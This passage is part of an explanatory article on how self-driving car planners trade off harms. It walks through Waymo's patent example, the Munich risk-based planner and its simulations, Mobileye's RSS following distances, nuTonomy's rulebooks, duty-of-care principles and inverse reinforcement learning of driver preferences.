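| A vehicle in the left-hand lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its current view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses its current view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
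| The car can't make a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if it plans one, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

If the car is going straight on, the penalties for changing lanes add up to 8 points. Knowing the colour of the light is worth 100 points on the same scale. The car has a 60 per cent chance of reading the light correctly from behind the truck and a 90 per cent chance from the left-hand lane, so moving is worth 30 points. Subtracting the penalties leaves a score of 22, above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car plans to turn right, the score falls to −28 and it stays behind the truck.

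Teller and Lombrozo describe these details as illustrative, and the numbers would make little sense as real prices. If hitting a pedestrian always caused a death, and each death were valued at $14.2 million, the figure used by the US Department of Transportation, one point would be worth $142 and a missed turn would cost $7,100.

Changing one magnitude can change the car's decision or leave it the same. If an engineer doubles the figure for hitting a pedestrian to 200,000, the total rises by one point and the car still changes lanes. It would stay in its lane only if the figure reached 1.3 million, or if the pedestrian were 13 times as likely to appear. But if the engineer lowers the figure for a missed turn from 50 to 10, the car will change lanes even before a right turn. It then takes every crash risk in the table, although the engineer has not changed the magnitude of a crash.

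Teller and Lombrozo also suggest that a crash with a police car or an ambulance might have a higher magnitude than one with another vehicle. Their 2022 patent of the same title belongs to Waymo, so the company was still pursuing the idea ten years later. The patent is not evidence that any of Waymo's cars work this way.

### From a collision to a harm score

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a much fuller design from the Technical University of Munich, whose code is public. The planner estimates the risk to each road user for every path it considers. It sets aside paths that are too dangerous and scores the rest with a cost function.

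The harm model covers injuries to people and ignores damage to property. It also leaves out personal characteristics such as age and gender. Its main input is the sudden change of speed that a collision would cause. For road user A in a collision with road user B, this is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 47 km/h and the car's by about 3 km/h. The model then converts the change of speed into a harm score between 0 and 1:

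H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from US crash records, and c_area depends on which part of a vehicle the collision affects. People protected by a vehicle have different constants from vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

H is the estimated probability of an injury that is at least serious on a standard medical scale, so a death counts for no more than a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoided judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But giving both outcomes the same score doesn't avoid that judgment, because it treats them as equally bad.

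The crash records were also biased, making a collision on the driver's side look worse than the same collision on the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger and colleagues made the values the same for both sides. Otherwise, the planner would have given slightly less weight to a front-seat passenger than to a driver.

To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where each road user will be at each moment. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, gives the details. Each prediction is a two-dimensional bell curve around the most likely position. The planner adds up the part of the curve that overlaps with the space the car would occupy:

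p ≈ ∫∫ PDF(x, y) dx dy

where PDF is the height of the curve at each point. The risk to a road user at that moment is p × H, and the risk of the whole path is the highest value at any moment. The calculation covers uncertainty about other people's movements but leaves out errors in the car's sensors and steering.

### Five principles in one planner

With a risk R for each of the n road users, the planner has to decide which path divides the risks best. Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles in a formula:

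- Overall risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n
- Equality: J_E = the average difference |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of road users
- Priority for the worst-off: J_M = (the largest H)^γ
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + r_nR_n, where each r is at least 0 and less than 1

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The w's are the weights of the principles. The term for the worst-off, also called maximin, ignores how likely the harm is, and the exponent γ reduces it to a size comparable with the other terms.

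The software discounts the risk to people who would be responsible for a collision. Together, the overall-risk and responsibility terms count each person's risk at (1 − r) of its full value. If a cyclist rides through a red light and the software sets r at 0.3, the cyclist's risk counts for 70 per cent in that part of the formula. Because r is always below 1, the formula never rewards endangering someone who breaks the rules. To assign responsibility, the software works out the area each road user could reach physically and legally, and checks whether a possible collision lies outside it. It also slightly discounts the risk to drivers just for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road. Geisslinger leaves the exact values of r to future research, although they would determine how much less a careless pedestrian's safety counts.

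None of the principles works well alone. In one of the thesis's examples, a planner designed only to equalise harm would choose certain, maximum harm for two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option harms both equally. A planner designed only to minimise overall risk would expose one person to a 50 per cent chance of maximum harm rather than expose two people to a 50 per cent chance of moderate harm.

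Geisslinger and colleagues divide by n to make the costs independent of the number of road users, but this can make one person's safety count for less when the car detects more of them. Suppose a path puts a cyclist at a risk of 1 in 100,000 and nobody else at any risk. With two road users in the scene, J_B is 1 in 200,000. With twenty, it is 1 in 2 million, and the equality term also shrinks to a tenth. The penalty for delay stays the same, so these terms give the cyclist's safety a tenth of its former weight against the passengers' time, only because the car has detected some distant traffic.

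The remaining principle, a maximum acceptable risk, limits this problem. The planner considers paths above the limit only if no other path is available, and it then ignores speed and comfort. In one simulation, the car is stuck behind a slow scooter with trucks approaching in the other lane. It overtakes when there is no limit but stays behind when the limit is 1 in 10 million, although no rule about scooters or passing distances requires it to.

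A stricter risk limit can make a planner less safe. When Geisslinger added limits to a planner that otherwise ignored risk, a limit of 1 in 10,000 reduced the average risk by about a third. At 1 in a million, the average was 21 per cent higher than at 1 in 10,000. One likely reason is that a very strict limit often rules out every path, in which case it no longer separates the most dangerous paths from the rest.

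### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from Europe, the United States and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the simulations could not test the responsibility principle.

The original tests weighted the other principles in the formula equally. The calculated risks to vulnerable road users were much lower with this planner than with one that minimised only its own car's risk. But the simulated accidents caused similar harm to people outside the car under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

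For his thesis, Geisslinger took the weights from a survey: 0.53 for overall risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. The table below sums the harm scores from all accidents in another 2,000 simulations.

| What the planner minimised | Harm in own car | Harm in other vehicles | Harm to vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
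| Overall risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Own risk only (selfish) | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the survey weights reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56 per cent but total harm by only 2 per cent. Harm rose by 0.51 in the driverless car and by 1.07 in other vehicles, so people in other vehicles bore about two-thirds of the increase, although Geisslinger describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the driverless car. These increases are small, though. Nobody's harm score can exceed 1, and an increase of 1.07 could come from as few as two crashes.

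The extra principles seem to have achieved little, since minimising overall risk alone protected vulnerable road users almost as well and caused less harm in total. Minimising the worst possible harm, which is supposed to help the worst-off, caused more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as minimising overall risk. A planner that minimises the worst possible harm ignores probability, so it will choose a likely injury over a remote chance of a slightly worse one.

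### Principles that conflict

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the planner in a 2023 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the journal that had published it. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo argued that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

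Maximin looks vulnerable to the complaint about context. The philosopher John Rawls proposed giving priority to the worst-off in the design of a society's basic institutions, and applying that idea to a two-second manoeuvre requires a separate argument.

The principles conflict. Geisslinger compared the paths a planner would choose under each one, and for every pair of principles there were scenarios in which the two choices would put the car, on average, more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. He treats such disagreements as a reason to combine the principles, since each corrects the excesses of the others. A weighted sum resolves every conflict, but the weights determine how, and nothing in Rawls or the theory of risk explains why equality should get a weight of 0.12.

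### Learning a price for risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, build on the Munich approach but train their system, EthicAR, by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. EthicAR earns rewards for driving well and separately incurs a cost for ethical risk, which combines the probability of a collision with its severity. Training searches for a policy π that solves:

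max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ × (D(π) − η)

J is the expected reward, D is the expected total ethical cost and η is a limit on that cost. The multiplier λ sets how much reward a unit of ethical cost offsets. Training raises λ when the car exceeds the limit and lowers it when the car is well within the limit. The engineers choose how much risk is acceptable by setting η, and training finds the λ that keeps the car within that limit.

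Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training process replays them more often. Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR reduced ethical risk compared with other methods while maintaining its driving performance. The trained network outputs only a target position, a target speed and the time to reach them. The penalties for harm are in the training code, so an engineer who inspected only the finished network might find no number for the harm of hitting a cyclist.

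### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the Munich planner for considering risk only from the driverless car's perspective. They argue that the same collision may hurt one party far more than the other, and that a driver who has the car in a blind spot can't predict its movements well. The complaint about severity seems mistaken, because the Munich harm model gives a cyclist and a driver very different scores for the same crash. The point about blind spots is better, because a lane change that is safe according to the car's sensors can still surprise the driver beside it.

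One motion planner estimates how well others can predict the car's movements, and it can minimise the car's own risk, everyone else's risk or the average of the two. Tests covered 683 simulated scenarios, including 547 at T-junctions. In one of these, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when the planner minimised only the car's own risk, but let the vehicle pass when the planner minimised the average.

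Across all the scenarios, minimising average risk instead of only the driverless car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Considering only other people's risk worked worst, because it put the driverless car in considerable danger without consistently protecting anyone else much better.

The result is encouraging, but these percentages are planners' estimates of risk rather than counts of crashes. The planner that did best also minimised the same quantity that Tolksdorf and colleagues used to compare overall risk. They set other people's uncertainty by hand, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. The average gives a unit of risk to the driverless car the same weight as a unit of risk to anyone else.

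### Goodall's case for and against

Goodall supports this general approach, which he calls risk management. After a crash, investigators could trace the car's calculations to see why it acted as it did, and engineers could adjust the magnitudes assigned to harms to match society's preferences. Risk management also produces a decision in every situation, while a car with conflicting rules might have to fall back on stopping, even on a fast road.

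The Munich planner is only partly transparent in this sense. Anyone can read the harm formula, but a neural network supplies the collision probabilities. If the car hit a cyclist because the network had predicted that the cyclist would ride straight on, investigators could find the faulty prediction without being able to explain why the network made it.

Goodall also raises several objections to risk management, including that it can transfer risk from some people to others without their consent, as when a car keeps away from trucks by driving closer to small cars. The Munich results suggest that a planner designed for fairness can do this too, since the people in other vehicles never agreed to take on risk for the sake of cyclists. The equality term does not solve the problem, because it counts the size of each person's risk but ignores what the person gains from it. It therefore treats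 a passenger who chose a fast journey like a pedestrian who gets nothing from the car's speed.

Goodall's case of the two motorcyclists, only one wearing a helmet, is simpler because the Munich harm model contains no information about helmets, so the car would not single out the rider who wears one. But the model gives lower harm scores to people inside vehicles, so a planner that minimises overall risk will tend to move danger towards them, much as a planner that accounted for helmets would move it towards the helmeted rider. Most people would probably accept this for cars and reject it for helmets. Engineers have to make that distinction when they choose which facts about a person the harm model may use.

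He is also wary of using the value of a statistical life when death is nearly certain, and suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

Giving extra weight to near-certain death fits how much people will spend to rescue an identified person, but it could lead to more deaths. Suppose one path would certainly kill one person, and another would give each of 20 people a 10 per cent chance of dying. A planner that minimises expected deaths would take the first path. With enough extra weight on near-certain death, it would take the second, and two people would die on average. Many people might still prefer that, because it gives everyone a good chance of surviving. The Munich planner's maximin term does not capture this preference, since it gives a remote chance of a harm the same score as a near-certainty.

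### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues think the weights should come from a social consensus among all road users. They also say that different countries, cultures or even individuals may want different weights, and that users should have a choice. These aims conflict if a car's owner can choose weights that favour passengers, because a cyclist beside the car has no say in that choice. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a later book that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save.

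Geisslinger surveyed people to find out what they want. Participants chose between two ways of dividing risk between two strangers, with no cars involved. In one example, option A gives one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and the other person no risk. Option B gives one person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 either way. The difference between the two people's risks is 0.48 under A and 0.08 under B, while the worst possible harm is 0.6 under A and 1.0 under B. Anyone who chooses A gives more weight to limiting the worst possible harm than to equality. Nine such answers narrow down a person's weights.

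The weights in the thesis are averages from the 247 participants who remained after Geisslinger removed anyone who answered a question in less than two seconds. The three principles could account for all nine answers from 81 per cent of the participants, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. This is good evidence that the principles capture something people care about, but weak evidence of a consensus, because individual weights for the worst-off varied very widely. About 80 per cent of the participants were men, most were German, and Geisslinger recruited them through LinkedIn and a journal article.

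The weights may also mean something different in the planner than in the survey. In the survey example, the worst-off principle uses the harm score itself, while the planner raises this score to the power γ. Participants weighed chances such as 20 and 80 per cent, whereas the average risk to the driverless car in the simulations was about 1 in 30,000. People who give equality little weight when someone is likely to be hurt may feel differently about tiny risks that fall on the same group every day.

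Above all, the survey did not ask how much danger the car should accept for a faster journey. The participants helped to decide how the car should divide danger among people, but Geisslinger, an engineer, set the weight of risk against speed by experiment and kept it fixed in all the simulations.

Outsiders can find such gaps because Geisslinger published his formulas and weights. As of February 2023, his planner had run only in simulation, and TUM planned to test it on a research vehicle called EDGAR (*Autonomous driving*, 2023). Much less is public about the planners in commercial robotaxis. Researchers can audit reward functions that appear in academic papers, but a company's patents may contain only invented numbers, like those in the example of the car behind the truck. Waymo publishes its crash rates, which show that its cars seldom hurt anyone, but not how much delay a car would accept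 to give a cyclist another 10 cm of room.

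## Using rules and priority orders in place of numbers

A company that doesn't want to assign a number to a cyclist's injury could give its cars rules instead. The simplest rule would be never to hurt anyone, but a computer would follow it literally. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, considers a car that obeys the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The car could not brake hard, because its passengers might get whiplash, and it might never leave the driveway. Engineers have therefore looked for rules that let a car take some risks without comparing one person's injury with another's.

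### A safe distance with a proof

The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present it as a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care not to harm others. They want a car that never causes a crash, but accept that no car can avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can do nothing about a driver who swerves into it.

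RSS has five rules. A car must not hit the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way when someone else ignores it. It must be careful where it can't see far. It must also avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* explains that this last rule applies even if the car has to break a rule about lane markings.

The first rule requires a minimum following distance. Imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as RSS assumes it can. The car behind keeps accelerating for its whole response time and then brakes at a guaranteed rate. The two will not touch if the gap is at least:

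d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, b is its guaranteed braking, and B is the front car's maximum braking under RSS's assumptions. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

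Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The gap then depends on the guaranteed braking:

b = 4 m/s²: 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = about 103 metres

b = 6 m/s²: 30 + 1 + 85.3 − 56.25 = about 60 metres

Both gaps satisfy the formula, but they carry different risks. Suppose the rear car can actually brake at 6 m/s², and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the expected 8. With the 60-metre gap, the rear car could hit it at about 42 km/h. With the 103-metre gap, the rear car would stop about 31 metres short. The larger gap also uses more of the road, so whoever chooses b is trading safety against other people's time. If every car were 5 metres long and kept the minimum distance, a lane could carry about 1,660 cars an hour with the smaller gap and 1,000 with the larger one.

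B is the hardest braking a car assumes of the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set values such as B. Mobileye likewise says that regulation must define the "reasonable risk" a car may take, for example when it passes parked cars that might hide a child.

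RSS adds a proof, by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, that a car cannot hit the one in front if it brakes as required whenever the gap falls below the minimum, as long as the assumptions hold. The car can check each of its neighbours separately and obey the strictest limit. If everyone on the road did the same, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model, including the case of two cars driving towards each other, in which both share responsibility for avoiding a crash.

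The proof is attractive because showing statistically that a car is safe takes a long time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and thought the public would demand a machine a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would start again whenever an engineer changed the planning software. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are less than 1 per cent of that. But the proof covers only the car's decisions, not cases where the sensors miss a pedestrian.

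### Ranking the rules

Traffic rules sometimes conflict, as when a parked van blocks the lane and a car can pass only by crossing a solid line. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, dealt with such conflicts by ranking the rules in what they called a rulebook (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*).

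Each rule in a rulebook has a score that measures how badly an outcome violates it. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above 45 km/h. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy a collision transfers to human bodies. Some rules rank above others, and some pairs have no ranking. One outcome is at least as good as another if, whenever it does worse on one rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one.

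Censi and colleagues work through four paths that a car could take when it meets an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past in lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| C: cross the boundary | No | Yes | No | Third shortest |
| D: cross it with a wider swing | No | Yes | No | Longest |

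The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule about length ranks lowest. The rules about lane boundaries and clearance are in between, with neither ranked above the other. All the other paths beat A, and C beats D because it is shorter, but this ordering doesn't determine whether B or C is better. The car takes C if the engineers rank clearance above lane boundaries, and B if they rank lane boundaries first.

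The ranking settles the conflict without anyone having to decide how many centimetres of clearance are worth crossing a line. Someone still has to set the minimum clearance, and Censi and colleagues suggest learning this number from data so that cars fit in with local driving. A car that ranks clearance first will cross the line to gain the last centimetre needed to reach that minimum, but not to gain one more. Engineers can also give two rules the same rank and combine them by adding their scores, each multiplied by a coefficient, which is a cost function on a smaller scale.

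Rulebooks can also rank collisions. In one test, Censi and colleagues gave a planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards the car. One was in the car's own lane, going the wrong way, and the other was in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved towards the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault counted as worse, the planner kept the car in its lane, even though the impact would be faster.

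By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the vehicle in its own lane at about 15 km/h, so little was at stake. But a strict ranking would give the same answer even if staying in lane meant a far more violent crash. The ranking encodes a weighting of harms without using numbers, and it puts blame above any difference in severity. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, rather than engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate.

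Their production software had about 15 rules in 2019. They estimated that covering every traffic rule in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### Pedestrians first, then vehicles, then objects

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a much shorter list. The two Stanford engineers distinguish costs, which a planner can trade against each other, from constraints, which it must not violate. Making a collision a million times as costly as a sharp turn can cause erratic steering, they argue, and it hides the fact that avoiding the collision simply matters more. They would use three constraints:

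1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule.
3. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding it would break the first or second rule.

To follow these rules, a car only has to recognise what kind of thing is in front of it. It doesn't have to estimate injuries, and Gerdes and Thornton doubt that sensors can support such estimates. They concede that the rules will not always produce the best overall result, since a pedestrian's minor injury might cost society less than serious damage to property. They suggest that people might accept this in return for cars that clearly give priority to human life.

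When a car can't satisfy all its constraints, Gerdes and Thornton would have the software replace each one with a very high penalty, with larger penalties for higher-ranked rules. An order that looks absolute thus becomes a set of weights in an emergency, when it matters most. They treat traffic laws less strictly from the start. In their simulations, a car that may never cross a lane boundary stops behind an obstacle and stays there, while a lower penalty for crossing lets it drive around the obstacle.

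### Duties in place of outcomes

Gerdes later joined a group that looked to the law for a ranking. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argue that legislators and courts have already balanced safety against mobility, so a car that meets its legal duties needs no further theory about whose life matters more. In most ordinary situations, it can meet its duties to everyone at once.

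For the remaining cases, their first principle is that a car owes a duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one person to help another. The car may break a traffic rule if this is the only way to avoid an imminent collision, following the rule would do more harm, and breaking it would not breach the duty of care to anyone else. US law already accepts a similar defence of necessity for drivers who admit breaking a rule. Sometimes the rule itself allows the manoeuvre. A Texas court held that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

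Suppose a pedestrian steps out just in front of a car. If the next lane is empty, the car should swerve into it, regardless of the road markings. If swerving would mean hitting an oncoming car, it should stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can. The number of people in the oncoming car and the pedestrian's age do not affect this choice. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as a harm, whatever its severity, so the car never has to compare injuries.

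This is an appealing answer to trolley cases, but engineers still have to express the duty as a distance. D'Amato and colleagues would surround the car with a "duty of care envelope", whose size depends on its speed, the road surface and whether the other party is a vulnerable road user. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car, which could swerve to safety by passing 70 centimetres from an oncoming vehicle. The car swerves if the engineers have set the minimum gap at 50 centimetres, but stays in its lane and hits the cyclist if they have set it at a metre. D'Amato and colleagues regard the RSS following distance as considerably greater than the legal duty requires, and warn that an overly cautious envelope could rule out an escape that would have worked.

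Duties also leave much of ordinary driving undecided. The car between a truck and a small car may have enough room to meet its duty to both drivers and still move half a metre either way. Its position within that space divides the risk between the two drivers, and no duty determines what that position should be.

### A 1 per cent chance of avoiding a crash

Goodall objects that the strict priority order Gerdes and Thornton proposed can make a car act recklessly. A car that must avoid other vehicles if it can might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of escaping a collision, when it could have braked and accepted a minor one. If braking would certainly cause a crash at 15 km/h, and accelerating would carry a 99 per cent chance of a crash at 60 km/h, a rule based only on the chance of a collision would make the car accelerate.

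A rulebook can easily fix this version with a rule that scores collisions by their energy. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so accelerating has about 16 times the expected energy of braking, and the rule makes the car brake.

The problem is harder to fix when the two harms fall under different rules. If avoiding pedestrians ranks above avoiding vehicles, the car should accept a head-on crash that is certain to happen to eliminate a 1 per cent chance of brushing against a pedestrian. Goodall's 2014 paper adapts a case from the psychologist Gary Marcus in which a bus veers into a car's lane on a bridge. The car can hit the bus in a moderate crash, try to squeeze past it, which would probably fail, or drive off the bridge. Taken literally, Gerdes and Thornton's three rules favour driving off the bridge, because then the car hits neither a pedestrian nor a vehicle. Engineers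 could add a rule about bridges, but Goodall doubts that anyone could foresee every such case.

Engineers could also program the car to ignore small risks to pedestrians, such as those below 1 in 1,000. The car would then expose a pedestrian to a risk of 0.9 in 1,000 to avoid scratching its paint on a bollard, but would crash into a truck to avoid a risk of 1.1 in 1,000. The threshold stops the car from endangering its occupants to avoid very small risks to pedestrians, but it makes the car's behavior change abruptly at a point that somebody has to choose.

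A tolerance avoids the jump by treating two paths as equally safe for pedestrians if their risks differ by less than, say, 1 in 10,000. But this can lead the planner in circles. Suppose that it has three paths:

| Path | Risk of hitting a pedestrian | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 seconds |
| B | 0.8 in 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| C | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0 |

B beats A because the two count as equally safe and B is quicker. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because C is riskier than A by more than the tolerance. The planner could compare every path with the safest one, which would lead it to choose B. But if roadworks then closed A, B would become the safest path and the planner would switch to C, even though neither B nor C had changed.

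The weighted penalties that Gerdes and Thornton use in emergencies avoid both problems, but they are exchange rates between harms. Goodall's objection is therefore very strong against a strict order, but weaker against the designs engineers have built, which are not fully strict and avoid the objection by using some of the numbers that the rules were meant to replace.

### What rules achieve

Rules still have advantages over a single sum. A driver can learn that driverless cars keep a certain distance and plan accordingly, which is difficult if the distance depends on a dozen penalties. After a crash, investigators can use the speeds and positions of two cars to check which one failed to respond properly under RSS, even if a neural network chose the manoeuvre. IEEE (2023), an engineers' association, argues in a white paper that formal models such as RSS offer certainty because engineers can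 verify them.

Rules can also keep facts about individuals out of the decision. None of these designs requires data on anyone's age or on whether a motorcyclist is wearing a helmet. Gerdes and Thornton do favour pedestrians and cyclists as a group, but only because they lack protection. D'Amato and colleagues point out that if cars reliably obey the traffic code, legislators who lower a speed limit know that the cars will slow down, which they can't assume about human drivers.

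People can probably agree on 60 metres more easily than on the price of a life, but the distance doesn't show what trade-off they have accepted, and neither does a council's rule that drivers leave cyclists 1.5 metres. If a regulator set b at 6 m/s², the rule would be explicit, but the weight it gave to lives against time would remain implicit until somebody worked out how often cars brake harder than that.

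### Rules on the road in 2025 and 2026

In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a self-driving system to fail no more often than human drivers do, whereas they previously called for a thousandfold improvement. They also require the system's provider to be transparent about the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

The idea of writing down assumptions about other road users has spread beyond the company, and IEEE published a standard on it in 2022. According to IEEE (2026), a guide to applying the standard followed in April 2025, and an amendment in May 2026 added further scenarios and kinds of road user. The working group's voting members include companies with very different software, among them Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora. Agreeing on which assumptions to consider is easier than agreeing on their values,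 and a company still needs a figure for each one, such as how hard the car in front might brake.

The driverless version of Volkswagen's ID. Buzz van, which is meant for commercial service, also uses a driving policy based on RSS, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. The article reported plans for Uber to use the vans in Los Angeles and Lyft in Dallas from 2026. In June 2026 Mobileye announced that it would also launch its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). Mobileye would then compete with the carmakers that buy its self-driving system.

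## Learning the priorities from human behaviour and judgement

Rules still need figures, such as how much room to leave beside a cyclist. Engineers who don't want to choose those figures themselves can try to learn them from people, by studying how they drive, asking them what a car should do, or showing them two clips of driving and asking which is better. These methods work much better for everyday choices, such as how early to brake for a junction, than for deciding how much weight to give a death.

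### Finding the weights behind recorded driving

The simplest method is to imitate human drivers. Engineers record a car's camera images and the driver's actions, then train a neural network to predict the actions from the images. They don't have to write a formula for harm, but they also have no separate setting for each priority.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover those priorities. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. With costs in place of rewards, their formula for the probability that a driver takes a path is:

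P(path) = exp(−θ·f) / Z

Here f is the list of the path's features and θ is the list of their weights. The path's total cost, θ·f, is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Z is the sum of exp(−θ·f) over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7, so the formula allows for drivers who don't always take the best route. "Maximum entropy" means that the formula assumes no preferences beyond those needed to match the features of the routes drivers actually took.

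The most likely route under the model that Ziebart and colleagues fitted shared on average 79 per cent of its distance with the route a driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. They assumed that drivers balance time, safety, stress and fuel, but none of their model's features measured danger. If the drivers avoided local roads because children play there, the model would show only that they disliked local roads.

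### Why the weight on a death is hard to find

Engineers could add deaths to the list of features. But at the US rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, the taxi records would contain about 0.001 deaths, and a dataset with no deaths causes an odd failure. The fitting procedure adjusts each weight until the model predicts as much of that feature as the data contain. For deaths:

improvement in fit from raising the weight slightly ∝ deaths the model predicts − deaths in the data

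If the data contain no deaths, the right-hand side is always positive, so a higher weight always fits better and no finite weight is best. Engineers often prevent this by subtracting a penalty for large weights. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), which applies the same formula to small personal vehicles, subtracts 0.001 times the sum of the squared weights. With such a penalty and no deaths in the data, the weight on a death would depend heavily on a number that engineers chose to keep the calculation stable.

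The risk of death is a better feature, because it is present on every trip. In the earlier example of the cyclist, waiting costs 20 seconds, at 0.1 points a second, and avoids a 1 in 2 million chance of a collision. If a driver can only wait or cross the centreline, the formula predicts:

| Collision penalty | Drivers who wait |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 95.3% |
| 20 million | 99.97% |
| 100 million | Practically all |

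To tell a penalty of 20 million from one of 100 million, researchers would have to watch thousands of drivers in the same situation and find the 1 in 3,000 who pulls out. That driver may have failed to notice the oncoming car. If every driver's true penalty were 100 million, but 1 in 21 misjudged the gap and pulled out, the formula would treat these mistakes as preferences and give a penalty of about 10 million.

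Better data can solve part of the problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour does not determine a reward function. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is optimal, and two different rewards may make the same actions optimal in the situations observed. Observing people in more varied situations helps with the last. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that under a noisy model of choice, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. But the same reward has to apply in both environments, and the model of the noise has to be right.

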